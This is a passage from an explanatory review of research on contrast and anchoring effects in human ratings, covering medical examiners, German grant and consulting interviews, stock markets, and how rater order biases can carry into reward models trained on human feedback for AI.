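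Some of the evidence that knowledge reduces anchoring is weaker than it looks. Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2017), in *It's education, not gender*, asked 188 people in Mannheim what they would charge for ten minutes of office work. People whose instructions gave example prices of about 50 cents asked for €4.45 on average, while those who saw examples of about €5 asked for €8.01. People with a university degree asked for amounts that were on average €7.46 away from the examples, compared with €2.67 for people without one. Beblo and colleagues conclude that education reduces anchoring.

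But both averages were above the example prices, so anyone who asked for more money would usually be further from the examples. Graduates may simply have put a higher price on their time. A better test would compare how much the examples changed graduates' demands with how much they changed other people's. Beblo and colleagues also used being in work as a sign of experience with wages, but it made no reliable difference when they combined the two groups.

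The studies of professionals and the studies of knowledge therefore conflict less than they first seem to. Knowledge helps when it rules out the anchor or leaves little doubt about the answer. The legal professionals had plenty of knowledge, but in the experiment with random demands, their sentences ranged from acquittal to 12 months on probation. The demands of three and nine months both fell within that range, so their expertise gave them no reason to reject either.

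Essay marking falls in between. An experienced marker will easily reject a colleague's 9 for an essay that deserves a 3. But if the essay deserves a 6, the marker may find both 5 and 7 defensible, and a colleague's mark can still influence which one they give. Experience may therefore prevent the worst errors but leave small ones, which matter most near grade boundaries.

### Contrast in speed dating and the stock market

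Hartzmark and Shue (2018) point out in *A Tough Act to Follow* that most studies of contrast effects have taken place in laboratories. One exception they cite is a 2014 study of speed dating by Saurabh Bhargava and Ray Fisman. People were less likely to want to see someone again if the person they had met just before was attractive. Only recent partners had this effect, which suggests that people were not simply learning what to expect or limiting how many times they said yes. The effect came almost entirely from men.

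The contrast effect weakened as the daters gained experience, but it didn't disappear. They got no feedback on whether a choice was right, so the weakening fits the idea that having more people to compare against reduces the influence of the latest one. The study cannot show whether the daters' choices became better, because a dater's wish to see someone again has no correct value.

Investors get much more feedback. Hartzmark and Shue studied the stock market's reaction when American companies announce their quarterly earnings. Analysts forecast the earnings beforehand, and the share price tends to rise if the company beats the forecast. If a company earns 14 cents a share when analysts forecast 10, investors have to judge how good that news is, and their judgement should not depend on whether other companies did well the day before.

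Investors' reaction to a company's earnings seems to depend on what other companies announced the day before. Hartzmark and Shue compared days that followed the best tenth of earnings surprises from large companies with days that followed the worst tenth. For the same earnings news, an announcing company's return was 0.53 percentage points lower after the best surprises, a difference of $53 million for a company worth $10 billion. Companies usually schedule their announcements weeks ahead, so a weak company is no more likely than a strong one to follow good news.

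Yesterday's good news might also contain real information about today's company, for example if both sell cars. Hartzmark and Shue argue against this explanation because investors reacting sensibly to such information would have changed the price as soon as it came out. Instead, yesterday's surprise predicted how the price would move the next day, so prices were inaccurate as well as biased, and a trader could have profited from the error.

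Hartzmark and Shue had thought that full-time professionals who make repeated decisions might be less prone to contrast effects than people choosing a date or a house. Their results show that experienced investors did not trade enough to remove the error from prices. They don't show how biased the average professional is, because prices reflect the trades of both professionals and amateurs. Investors see the results of their trades quickly, but a share price can move by several per cent after an announcement for many other reasons. A trader would struggle to notice a distortion of half a per cent without analysing thousands of announcements.

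### Medical examiners in experiments

The most detailed evidence on experienced raters comes from a series of studies of doctors who assess other doctors and medical students. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) summarises the series and adds to it. The early experiments used a form of assessment in which a senior doctor watches a trainee with a patient and scores the trainee's skill.

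In the first experiment, 41 senior doctors who had used this assessment before watched videos of trainees in their first year after medical school. About half of the doctors saw three good performances and the rest saw three poor ones. Both groups then scored the same three borderline performances on a six-point scale. The average score was 2.7 after the good performances and 3.4 after the poor ones. The doctors gave a failing score in 55% of assessments after good performances and 24% after poor ones.

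Contrast accounted for 24% of the variance in the scores, while the doctors' general harshness or generosity accounted for 18%. For a borderline trainee, the order therefore mattered slightly more than having a harsh or generous examiner. Doctors with more years of practice did not give higher or lower scores overall, but we cannot tell from this whether they showed less contrast.

*'You're certainly relatively competent'* (Yeates, O'Neill and colleagues, 2013) extended the experiment to trainees of all levels. Senior doctors watched the same videos in either descending or ascending order of skill, assigned at random. The average score was 2.97 in the descending order and 3.50 in the ascending order, a difference of 0.52 standard deviations. The difference was clear for both good and borderline performances, so it was not limited to trainees who were hard to classify.

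The doctors also reported their confidence in each score. This confidence was unrelated to how much the order affected them, so an examination board could not find the biased scores by asking examiners which ones they doubted.

Yeates and colleagues also tried to reduce contrast by drawing on the doctors' experience. For each video, they asked the doctors what percentage of other first-year doctors would do better on the same task. If the doctors had a stable memory of the many trainees they had worked with, this question should have reminded them of the usual standard. Instead, those who saw the best trainees first said that 57% of others would do better, while those who saw the worst first said 43%. The videos had changed the doctors' idea of a typical trainee as well as their scores. Because every doctor answered the question, we cannot tell whether asking it reduced contrast slightly,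 but it clearly did not remove the effect.

According to range-frequency theory, a few videos should have barely affected the ratings of doctors with such long experience. But their answers suggest that they compared each trainee with the few they had just seen, and experience doesn't help much if raters don't draw on it.

The next experiment in the series, *Relatively speaking* (2015), tested how much recent experience it takes to influence a rater's scores. It divided 61 clinicians into three groups, which saw good, borderline and poor performances in different orders. Seeing a single performance was enough to change the score they gave the next one.

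| Performance scored | Score with nothing before it | Score after a contrasting performance | Size of effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, after a poor one | 4.36 | 5.01 | 1.3 |
| Borderline, after a good one | 3.55 | 2.96 | 0.7 |

The two effects are almost equal in points (0.65 and 0.59), but the first is larger in standard deviations because the clinicians agreed more closely about the good performance. Judging by the scores over the whole series of videos, the clinicians seem to have compared each trainee with an average of recent ones, not just the last.

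The clinicians also wrote comments, which the researchers analysed without knowing the order of the videos. The topics of the comments showed no contrast effect, but their tone was more favourable after a poor performance and less favourable after a good one. If contrast had changed only what the clinicians meant by a "4", their comments should have stayed the same. The earlier performance seems to have changed their impression of the later trainee, and a clearer definition of the scale would not correct that.

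### Contrast in real examinations

Yeates, Moreau and Eva (2015), in *Are Examiners' Judgments in OSCE-Style Assessments Influenced by Contrast Effects?*, analysed scores from a British clinical assessment in 2011 and from admission interviews at the University of Alberta in 2008. In both, candidates tended to score lower after stronger candidates, even though examiners might be more careful when a student's career depends on the result. The link was stronger with the average of the previous three scores than with the last score alone, and it explained up to 11% of the variance.

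Examiners still showed the pattern after judging several candidates, although the daters' case suggests that experience within a sequence can help a little.

Part of the pattern may be arithmetic, as it was for the Olympic divers. If an unbiased examiner sees ten candidates in random order, each score will correlate at about −0.22 with the average of the previous three, which would explain about 5% of the variance in that examiner's scores. The actual percentage depends on how many candidates each examiner saw and how the researchers combined the scores, but the 11% is weaker evidence of contrast than it appears.

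The 2022 study by Yeates and colleagues avoided this problem by having examiners score identical performances in different contexts. It used a real examination at Keele University's medical school, in which 113 third-year students performed a clinical task in each of a circuit of rooms. An examiner stayed in each room and gave every student between 6 and 27 points. Some examiners also scored videos of students between the live performances. By chance, some examiners saw a given video after stronger students and others saw it after weaker ones.

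The 157 scores from 38 examiners showed no sign of contrast. The videos averaged 19.5 after stronger students and 18.9 after weaker ones, a small difference in the opposite direction to contrast that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). Across all the scores from the examination, after allowing for the student, the examiner and the task, each extra point in the average of the previous three scores lowered the next by only 0.016 points, which was also indistinguishable from zero.

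Yeates and colleagues' study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect of the usual size if there had been one. From the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for the videos runs from a contrast effect of about 0.8 points to an assimilation effect of about 2.0. An effect of 0.8 points is about 0.2 standard deviations, well below the 0.5 to 1.3 in the experiments.

### Why these examiners showed no contrast

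Three things about the Keele examination could have helped. A few months earlier, the examiners had trained by scoring videos of students, then comparing and discussing their scores, which resembles frame-of-reference training. The score sheets also had prompts written for each task, whereas the doctors in the experiments had used a general scale. Finally, the examiners already knew the correct diagnosis.

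Knowing the diagnosis may make examiners less prone to contrast effects. A doctor who assesses a trainee with a real patient also has to work out what is wrong with the patient and make sure the treatment is safe. Yeates and colleagues suggest that this extra mental work makes contrast more likely. An examiner who already knows the diagnosis can give more attention to checking what the student does against the prompts.

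However, training and prompts do not seem to have given the examiners a common standard. Even after the researchers adjusted for which videos each examiner had scored, the examiners' average scores ranged from 13.2 to 26.1. These estimates are imprecise, but the differences between examiners were far too large to be due to chance. Yeates and colleagues accept that this counts against the idea that clearer standards prevented contrast. It also means that the scores could be inaccurate even without contrast, because a student's result depended heavily on which examiner scored them.

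The students may also have been too similar to produce much contrast. The previous students scored on average 3.6 points below the video in the weaker group and 3.1 points above it in the stronger group. Only 36% of the weaker runs averaged below the pass mark, and only 30% of the stronger runs averaged a score that counted as good. The experiments had put clearly good performances next to borderline or poor ones. If the students' similarity is the explanation, the same examiners might still show contrast when a very weak student follows three excellent ones.

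The evidence does not show which of these explanations is right, because all the examiners had the prompts and the diagnosis, and the researchers did not compare trained examiners with untrained ones. The 2015 analysis suggests that a formal examination is not enough by itself, because the examiners it covered also worked in a structured setting with written descriptions of behaviour.

### Scores that drift with repetition

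Repeated rating can also introduce its own error. The Keele examiners gave the same videos an average score of 19.9 when they saw them early in a session and 18.6 when they saw them late. This 1.3-point drift did not depend on whether the previous students had been strong or weak. Nearly a quarter of performances in the examination were within 1.3 points of the pass mark, so drift this large could have changed whether those students passed the task.

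The drift did not appear reliably in live students' scores, so it is less certain. Other research on clinical examinations has found drift in both directions. Yeates and colleagues describe one study in which scores rose by 0.88% with each successive task, and another in which they fell by 0.14%. Fatigue could explain either result, since a tired examiner might overlook mistakes or become impatient with them.

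Over longer periods, scores seem to rise. In *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?*, O'Connor and Cheema (2018) found that judges on a televised dance competition gave higher scores over 20 seasons, and that university professors gave higher grades when they taught the same course repeatedly. The dancers and students might have improved, so O'Connor and Cheema also ran an experiment in which people rated short stories in random order over two weeks. Their ratings also rose, although the later stories were no better on average.

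O'Connor and Cheema argue that scores rise because rating gets easier with practice, and people seem to mistake the pleasant feeling of an easy decision for a sign that the item is good. This kind of experience makes ratings less accurate, because two stories of the same quality get different scores depending on when someone reads them.

In *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, a review of research on clinical examinations, Chong, Taylor and colleagues (2017) report that untrained examiners give higher marks than trained ones. They suggest that examiners may judge candidates against their own ability and become harsher as their skill grows. They also call for more research on how lifetime experience affects scores.

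An examination board can't assume that its most experienced markers will be either generous or strict. It could check by mixing a few essays from earlier years, without their old marks, into each new batch. If a marker now gives those essays higher marks than before, the marker has become more generous, and a rise in the new students' marks may not mean they write better.

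## Information, training and experience in 37,000 real interviews

Few researchers have tested several remedies on people doing their normal work. *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2024) examines information, training and experience in 37,889 interviews from two German selection processes. The final version was published in *The Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

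The first process selects university students for a prestigious government-funded grant. About 48 candidates and eight interviewers, mostly former grant holders, meet for a weekend. Each interviewer sees 12 candidates one at a time, six a day, and rates them from 1 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a yes vote. Each candidate has two interviews and leads a group discussion, which a third person rates. To win a grant, a candidate needs at least two yes votes and 23 points in total. The data cover 29,466 interviews from the academic years 2013/14 to 2016/17.

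The second process is recruitment at a large consulting firm, with 8,423 interviews between 2017 and 2022. Interviewers there usually see three candidates a day and rate them from 1 to 3, where 3 is a recommendation to hire.

Neither organisation sets a quota for a single workshop or interview day, so a strong candidate doesn't take a place from the next candidate. The grant's interviewers also settle their ratings only after they have seen everyone, so they can correct early mistakes.

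### Random order and independent ratings

The grant programme gives candidates and interviewers ID numbers more or less at random, and a fixed timetable determines who meets whom and when. At the firm, the personnel department sets the schedule. In both processes, Radbruch and Schiprowski found no sign that strong candidates tended to follow strong or weak ones.

They measured each candidate's quality by averaging the ratings from the candidate's other two assessors. Those two had seen different candidates beforehand, so their ratings did not share the contrast error under study. The measure is rough, since it correlated with the interviewer's own rating at only 0.36 for the grant and 0.25 at the firm.

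Candidates received lower ratings when the previous candidate was better on this measure. In the grant programme, a previous candidate who was one standard deviation better lowered the next candidate's rating by 0.09 standard deviations, about a quarter of the effect of the same difference in that candidate's own quality. At the firm, the drop was 0.12 standard deviations, about half the effect of the candidate's own quality.

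Part of the negative correlation among the Olympic divers was arithmetical. To check for the same problem in the interviews, Radbruch and Schiprowski shuffled the order of each interviewer's candidates 2,000 times and repeated the analysis, since any purely arithmetical effect would also appear in the shuffled data. In the grant programme, the average effect in the shuffled data was 0.04 standard deviations, and the effect in the real order was clearly larger.

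### What a yes vote costs the next candidate

The votes show the same pattern. In the grant programme, 37% of interviews ended in a yes vote. A candidate's chance of getting one was about 6 percentage points lower if the previous candidate had, a relative drop of about 15%. At the firm, the chance of a recommendation fell by 13 points from an average of 31%, a relative drop of about 40%. In the grant programme, following a successful candidate hurt a candidate's chances about as much as having an interviewer one standard deviation stricter than average.

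The final committees did not remove the effect. Each candidate had three assessments, two of which could follow another candidate's interview. An extra yes vote for one of those two earlier candidates lowered the chance of a grant by 4.3 percentage points, compared with an average of 25%, and the chance of a job offer by 6 to 7 percentage points, compared with an average of 29%.

Contrast still accounts for only a small part of the error in these ratings. Each grant candidate's two interviewers gave ratings that correlated at about 0.34, so roughly 34% of the variance reflects quality that both recognised. The previous candidate affected a rating about a quarter as much as the candidate's own quality did. Because variance depends on the square of an effect, contrast accounts for about a sixteenth of that 34%, or 2% of the total. Removing it would raise the correlation between a rating and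 a candidate's underlying quality only from about 0.58 to 0.59. A remedy could therefore prevent some unfair rejections but barely improve the ratings overall.

### Telling interviewers about their own bias

In January 2023 the grant programme added a warning about contrast to the briefing that interviewers hear on the evening before their first interviews. The programme told them that candidates get higher ratings after a weak candidate and lower ratings after a strong one, and that this had affected its own admissions. It also told them that 39% of candidates received a yes vote if the previous candidate had not, compared with 33% if the previous candidate had.

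The briefing advised interviewers to concentrate on the selection criteria, go through the candidates in a different order when settling the final ratings, and think about the circumstances of each interview.

This warning was more informative than most laboratory warnings because it gave the direction of the bias and some idea of its size. But its figures were for votes, and interviewers have to correct ratings. A previous candidate who was one standard deviation better lowered the next rating by only about 0.16 points on the ten-point scale. The true effect is probably somewhat larger, since the quality measure is rough. Even so, interviewers rate in whole points, so the smallest correction they can make is one point, which would be far too big in a typical case.

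The warning did not seem to help. Earlier in the same season, a yes vote for one candidate lowered the next candidate's chance by 5.9 points. After the new briefing, the drop was 7.6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Radbruch and Schiprowski also compared this change with the change between the same months in earlier years, in case contrast varies with the season. By that comparison, the effect grew by 0.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4.8-point decrease to a 6.6-point increase.

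Radbruch and Schiprowski conclude that the briefing did not halve the effect. The votes alone do not establish this, because they are compatible with an improvement of 4.8 points, which would have removed most of the effect. When they used the independent quality measure instead of the previous vote, the estimates were more precise and narrowly ruled out a halving, but not a smaller benefit.

This test of awareness also had limits. Every workshop after the start of January was supposed to use the new text, so interviewers were not randomly assigned to hear it. The programme asked organisers to follow the text closely, but Radbruch and Schiprowski report no check that the organisers did so. The result is good evidence against relying on a short briefing, but weaker evidence against a reminder shown when an interviewer enters a rating.

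### Training, age and past sessions

About half of the grant's interviewers had taken a two-day interviewing course. A yes vote lowered the next candidate's chance by 5.8 percentage points among interviewers who hadn't taken the course and 5.5 points among those who had. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a contrast effect 2.6 points stronger among trained interviewers to one 3.2 points weaker, so the course might have halved the effect or made it considerably worse.

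Interviewers were not randomly assigned to the course, so a real benefit could be hidden if, for example, the programme's less confident interviewers were keener to attend. The course was general, as far as Radbruch and Schiprowski describe it, whereas the workshop that removed contrast among managers in 1975 taught them about that error by name. The finding therefore doesn't contradict the workshop's result, but it suggests that ordinary interviewer training is not enough. The consulting firm's interviewers all had professional training and used a highly standardised process, and they still showed strong contrast.

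Age made no clear difference to the contrast effect in the grant programme, and neither did managerial responsibility at the firm. Past interviewing did not help either. Grant interviewers at a first workshop showed about as much contrast as those who had already done three or more. At the firm, people with no earlier interview days showed about as much contrast as those with 12 or more.

Interviewers who had done more than one workshop gave ratings 0.13 standard deviations lower than the others, and the firm's more experienced interviewers were also stricter. But the quality of the candidates an interviewer had met over the previous year had no detectable effect on current ratings, so interviewers do not seem to judge new candidates against those they met in the past year.

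The grant's interviewers do get some feedback at the final meeting, where they hear how two colleagues rated each of their candidates. But the colleagues often disagree for reasons unrelated to order, and a typical contrast error is a fraction of a point, so an interviewer with 12 candidates would have little chance of noticing a pattern of contrast errors.

None of these comparisons is an experiment. The programme may invite its better interviewers back more often, and the firm may promote people who judge differently from their colleagues. Radbruch and Schiprowski note that a 2016 study by Chen, Moskowitz and Shue reached a different result. Asylum judges and loan officers in that study were also less likely to approve a case just after approving another, but the pattern was weaker among the more experienced.

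### Twelve interviews and a long lunch

Experience within the session reduced the contrast effect much more. In the second and third interviews of a grant workshop, a yes vote for the previous candidate lowered the next candidate's chance of a yes by about 10 percentage points. By the last three of the 12 interviews, the effect was about 3 points. At the firm, it fell from about 15 points in the second interview to 9 in the third. The grant's interviewers showed about as much contrast in their first three interviews as the firm's did, so the firm's larger average effect may come mainly from its short sessions.

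This comparison is stronger than the one between experienced and inexperienced interviewers, because the same people conducted early and late interviews and candidates did not choose their slots. Early and late interviews still differ in other ways, such as time of day and tiredness. Radbruch and Schiprowski do not report whether later ratings agreed better with those of other interviewers, so we don't know whether accuracy improved as the bias shrank.

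Contrast was also weaker after longer gaps between interviews. It was about half as strong after a gap of at least an hour, and close to zero when the previous interview was the day before. However, the timetable fixed these gaps, and the longest one within a day included a group discussion as well as lunch. Interviewers might have benefited from the rest, or from watching other candidates in between.

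Radbruch and Schiprowski compared cases in which the previous candidate had left 45 to 90 minutes earlier with cases in which the candidate before the previous one had left that long ago. The previous candidate still had the stronger influence, so time alone cannot explain the pattern. Another interview in between seems to weaken the memory of an earlier one more than time does.

### A model of what interviewers remember

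Radbruch and Schiprowski explain these results with a model of memory, which they adapted from the economists Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer:

V = q + s(q, n) × (q − n)

V is the value the interviewer gives the candidate, and q is the candidate's quality as the interviewer perceives it. The norm, n, is an average of the earlier candidates the interviewer remembers, weighted towards those most similar to the present one, including those seen close in time. The factor s measures how much attention the difference between q and n attracts, which rises as the difference grows. This difference raises the value given to a candidate above the norm and lowers it for one below.

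Suppose a candidate deserves a 6, the previous one deserved a 9, and everyone else the interviewer remembers deserved a 6. For simplicity, s stays at 0.2. If the interviewer remembers two candidates and weights them equally, n is 7.5 and V is 6 + 0.2 × (6 − 7.5) = 5.7. With ten remembered candidates, n is 6.3 and V is 5.94.

However, memory of earlier candidates fades. In the version of the model that Radbruch and Schiprowski fitted to the grant data, each earlier candidate has about 30% of the weight of the one who came next.

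| Candidates remembered | Weight of the previous candidate, equal memory | Value given | Weight of the previous candidate, fading memory | Value given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 5.70 | 0.77 | 5.54 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 5.94 | 0.70 | 5.58 |

Fading explains why years of interviewing don't help. At this rate, all the candidates before the last ten have a combined weight of less than one in 100,000, so an interviewer who has met 500 people is no better protected than one who has met ten.

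But the fading memory also makes it harder to explain why contrast fell so much within a session. Going from two remembered candidates to ten reduces the error in the example by only 9%, from 0.46 points to 0.42. Even going from one to ten reduces it by only 30%, whereas the observed effect on votes fell by about 70%. Radbruch and Schiprowski estimated the rate of fading from interviews that had at least three before them, so their estimate leaves out the early interviews, where contrast was strongest. The model can explain why contrast fell, but something else probably contributed to the size of the fall.

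The model is more accurate about which candidates interviewers contrast. The effect was about 8 points when the previous candidate resembled the current one more than the candidate two places earlier did, and about 2 points when the previous candidate resembled the current one less. Radbruch and Schiprowski judged resemblance by gender, field of study, migration background and whether the candidate was the first in the family to attend university.

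This is hard to reconcile with Mussweiler's account, in which similarity should encourage assimilation. Radbruch and Schiprowski suggest that interviewers are trying to tell candidates apart, so they notice even small differences in quality. They also tried a version of the model in which the norm acts as both an anchor and a point of contrast. It fitted slightly worse, partly because it predicted small assimilation effects that do not appear in the data.

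In an earlier version of the paper, Radbruch and Schiprowski (2021) used the model to estimate what would happen if interviewers compared everyone with a fixed standard instead of with remembered candidates. If the model is right, about 15% of grant candidates would get a different rating, and 8% of interviewers would rank a different person first.

### Learning the standard or expecting a change of luck

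Interviewers might have a sensible reason to lower the next rating after seeing a strong candidate. If they are unsure how good a grant holder should be, they could learn from that candidate that the standard is high. The fall in contrast during a session fits this explanation, because interviewers would adjust less as they became surer of the standard.

Three findings count against learning as the main explanation for the contrast effect. The most recent candidate had the most influence, whereas a rational learner would give every earlier candidate equal weight. Experienced interviewers showed just as much contrast as less experienced ones, although they already know the standard and learning should matter less to them. The previous candidate's influence was also no stronger when the other two assessors had agreed about that person, although a learner should respond more to clear evidence.

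Radbruch and Schiprowski accept that learning combined with a fading memory is harder to rule out. Some learning may well occur alongside contrast. The candidates an interviewer met *later* also slightly lowered a candidate's rating, which suggests that interviewers adjusted their standard at the end of the weekend. An unspoken target for the number of yes votes could have the same effect.

Another possible cause is the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a good draw is due after a bad one, or a bad one after a good one. An interviewer who has just met an excellent candidate might expect a weak one next and interpret the interview accordingly. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue favoured this explanation for the judges and loan officers they studied.

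It fits the interviews less well. Two yes votes in a row should make a third seem especially unlikely, but they did not lower the next candidate's chance by more than their separate effects combined. The previous candidate's quality also affected the next candidate's chance, even when the previous vote was the same. A simple belief that yes and no should alternate cannot explain this, although a belief that quality should alternate could.

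The firm scored different skills separately, which allows another test of whether contrast explains the results. The previous candidate's thinking skills lowered the next candidate's score for thinking skills by 0.096, but the previous candidate's social and leadership skills lowered it by only 0.035. An interviewer who merely expected a weaker candidate would have no reason to make that distinction. The social and leadership score showed a similar pattern, but the difference could be due to chance. Contrast is the best single explanation of all these findings, though the tests provide the strongest evidence against simple versions of the other explanations.

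### Changing the order, adding interviews and taking a second look

Since the briefing had failed, Radbruch and Schiprowski used their estimates to simulate other remedies, including putting dissimilar candidates next to each other. Their procedure starts with a random candidate and repeatedly adds the person least similar to the one just placed, relative to the candidate before that. Measuring similarity on all four characteristics reduced the simulated contrast in votes by about 40%, while using gender alone reduced it by about 20%.

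Radbruch and Schiprowski present this only as a proof of concept. It assumes that contrast would depend on similarity in the same way under the new order. A non-random order could also treat groups unequally. If women and men alternated and the women were stronger on average, men would usually follow a stronger candidate, and the remaining contrast would lower the men's ratings.

Holding more interviews would also help, because a lucky position in one can make up for an unlucky position in another. In the simulations, both organisations would need about ten assessments per candidate instead of three to halve the effect on final decisions. The extra interviews would be expensive, but they would also average out the much larger disagreements between interviewers. If every assessment were as consistent as a grant interview, the correlation between a candidate's average rating and underlying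 quality would rise from about 0.78 with three assessments to 0.92 with ten.

Another option, which needs fewer resources, is to flag the decisions that contrast is most likely to have changed. These are decisions where the deciding rating came just after a very strong or very weak candidate. For example, a grant candidate might have missed the threshold by one point after receiving a 7 just after someone else's 10. The committee could then discuss that candidate at more length or arrange another interview. Radbruch and Schiprowski did not test this procedure, and an organisation would have to choose between flagging many sound decisions and missing some distorted ones.

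## Contrast and anchoring in the feedback that trains AI

AI developers use people's ratings and comparisons, called human feedback, to shape models that answer millions of requests. A contrast error in an interview harms one candidate, but an error that recurs in this feedback can affect all of a model's answers. Whether contrast and anchoring effects reach the finished model depends on how developers turn the feedback into a training signal.

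### From ratings to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences, usually by showing them two answers to the same request and asking which is better, and use these preferences to train a reward model, which predicts how people would judge an answer. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. People never see most of these answers, so errors in the reward model can affect many more answers than the ones people judged.

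Human feedback is now only one part of training. Developers also use tasks such as mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. According to Lambert, human feedback mostly shapes style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Such preferences rarely have a correct answer, so raters' consistency is easier to measure than their accuracy.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

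P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.0 and answer B a score of 0.2, the formula predicts that people will choose A 69% of the time. In training, developers adjust the scores until the formula's predictions match the choices people made.

Random noise has a limited effect here. Suppose people would choose A 70% of the time, but one choice in ten flips by accident. A then wins 66% of the time, and the gap between the scores shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66. A stays ahead, and collecting more comparisons makes its lead more certain.

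More data does not shrink a systematic bias, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) shows with invented numbers. Suppose two answers are equally good, but a fifth of the comparisons take place under conditions that make raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the first. Raters then choose the first answer 53% of the time overall instead of 50%, and the reward model learns a score gap of 0.12 between equal answers. This shift is hard to tell from chance with 1,000 comparisons and unmistakable with 100,000, but its size stays the same, so more data only makes the reward model estimate this false gap more precisely.

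The last step of training can enlarge the gap. In an idealised version, this step multiplies the odds of the favoured answer over the other by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Contrast between successive items often acts more like noise than a shift of this kind. A reward model normally receives the request and the answer, but not what the rater read beforehand. If each rater sees a different random order, an answer will follow strong and weak ones about equally often, and the errors largely cancel out. The errors become systematic if all raters see the same order, or if one kind of answer keeps following strong ones.

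### The same agent after a strong or a weak one

*Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment* (Ramesh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports the first direct test of contrast in feedback to AI systems. Raters judged agents that played Atari video games. These agents learn by trial and error, repeating actions that earn a reward, and a person's rating can serve as the reward.

The researchers recruited 900 workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, for six trials of 150 people each. They randomly assigned each worker to watch a weak, middling or strong agent first. The worker rated its play from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), then watched and rated a middling agent, the target. Weak agents had reached about 10% of a top agent's score, middling ones 40% to 60%, and strong ones 100%. The videos hid the game score in the main trials.

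The researchers used as a baseline the first rating from workers who began with a middling agent, since those workers had seen nothing before it. In all three games, workers rated that agent above the baseline after seeing a weak agent and below it after seeing a strong one. The table shows how often a randomly chosen worker from each of these groups would differ from a randomly chosen baseline worker in the expected direction. The figures were calculated from the published test statistics, with ties counted as half, and would be 50% if there were no effect.

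| Game | Higher rating after a weak agent | Lower rating after a strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 66% | 66% |
| Beam Rider | 67% | 63% |
| Breakout | 69% | 64% |

The target always came second, but its position cannot explain ratings that moved in opposite directions. The groups were fairly small, with 31 to 41 people each, because only about 660 of the 900 workers remained after the researchers excluded those who had misunderstood the task.

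The other three trials also used Pong. In one, the game score was visible, which gave workers an independent measure of quality. Those who had seen the weak agent still gave the higher rating 73% of the time. Those who had seen the strong agent gave the lower one only 55% of the time, which could be due to chance. The other two trials used targets from later in an agent's training. The contrast effect was still clear when the target had completed 60% of its training, but not at 80%. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that by 80% the target played almost as well as the strong agent.

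The workers had no guidelines for judging the play, and each rated only two videos. Among the German interviewers, contrast was strongest at the start of a session, so the effect in these trials may be close to its maximum. Ramesh and colleagues did not test any remedy, but they mention earlier evidence that awareness and experience may help.

### Where the figure of 98% comes from

Ramesh and colleagues also report that contrast effects can reduce an agent's performance by up to 98%. This figure comes from a simulation without human raters. The researchers took the reward that the game itself provides and multiplied it by a factor, L, that started at 1 and fell as the agent's best score rose:

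simulated reward = L(best score so far) × game reward

The idea was that a trainer who has seen an excellent game becomes harder to please. The factor fell either linearly or exponentially, and it changed at every new record, every 2 million steps, or only once, halfway through the 10 million training steps. The table shows the agents' average scores over the last million steps.

| Change in the reward | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders | Beam Rider |
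|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 24.2 | 83.1 | 489.4 |
| Once, linear | 16.0 | 40.9 | 99.8 | 988.5 |
| Once, exponential | 4.1 | 0.4 | 57.2 | 121.9 |
| Every 2 million steps, linear | 6.9 | 9.3 | 104.1 | 1,107.0 |
| Every 2 million steps, exponential | 3.8 | 0.4 | 74.8 | 140.4 |
| Every record, linear | −20.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 527.5 |
| Every record, exponential | −6.8 | 0.3 | 43.8 | 239.7 |

The 98% refers to Breakout, where the score fell from 24.2 to 0.3 in the harshest condition. In the mildest condition, the Breakout score rose to 40.9, and agents in the other three games also did better than usual. Altered rewards led to higher scores in seven of the 24 cases. The table gives only averages, so we cannot tell how much the scores would vary if the researchers repeated training.

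The simulated trainer also behaves differently from the workers in the experiment. The workers gave higher ratings after a weak agent and lower ratings after a strong one, in response to the video they had just seen. The simulated trainer only gets stricter, and its ratings always depend on the agent's best game so far. The experiment does not show that people's ratings fall exponentially as an agent's record score rises.

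Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which behaviour earns the most. The damage therefore probably comes from changing that number during training, or from making rewards so small that the agent has little to learn from. The simulation is good evidence that a steep, lasting fall in feedback can ruin this kind of training, but it doesn't show how much harm the contrast effect that the researchers measured would do. It also gave each reward directly to the agent, whereas a reward model combines the judgements of many people.

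### Order effects in crowd labels

In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) looked for order effects in data that researchers use to train and test language software. They fitted a regression like the one for essay marks.

The direction of the effect depended on the task. In two tasks with only two possible answers, such as deciding which of two events happened first, workers tended to avoid repeating their previous answer. Either contrast or the gambler's fallacy could explain this. When workers scored translations on a 100-point scale, their scores moved slightly towards the previous score. The coefficient for the previous score was 0.03 among the most reliable workers and 0.19 among those whose work was poor enough to reject.

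The small coefficient of 0.03 probably understates the bias. The measure of quality was the average score from at least 15 workers who had all read the translations in the same order, so it included any bias they shared. Mathur and colleagues found that, with one worker's scores, translations that followed a good one averaged 0.18 standard deviations higher than translations that followed a poor one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12. If each worker had seen a separate random order, most of the error would have averaged out.

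The effect weakened as people worked through their 100 translations. Among the most reliable workers, the coefficient fell from 0.044 in the first third to 0.015 in the last. Contrast similarly fell during the interviews, although the bias in the translation task was assimilation.

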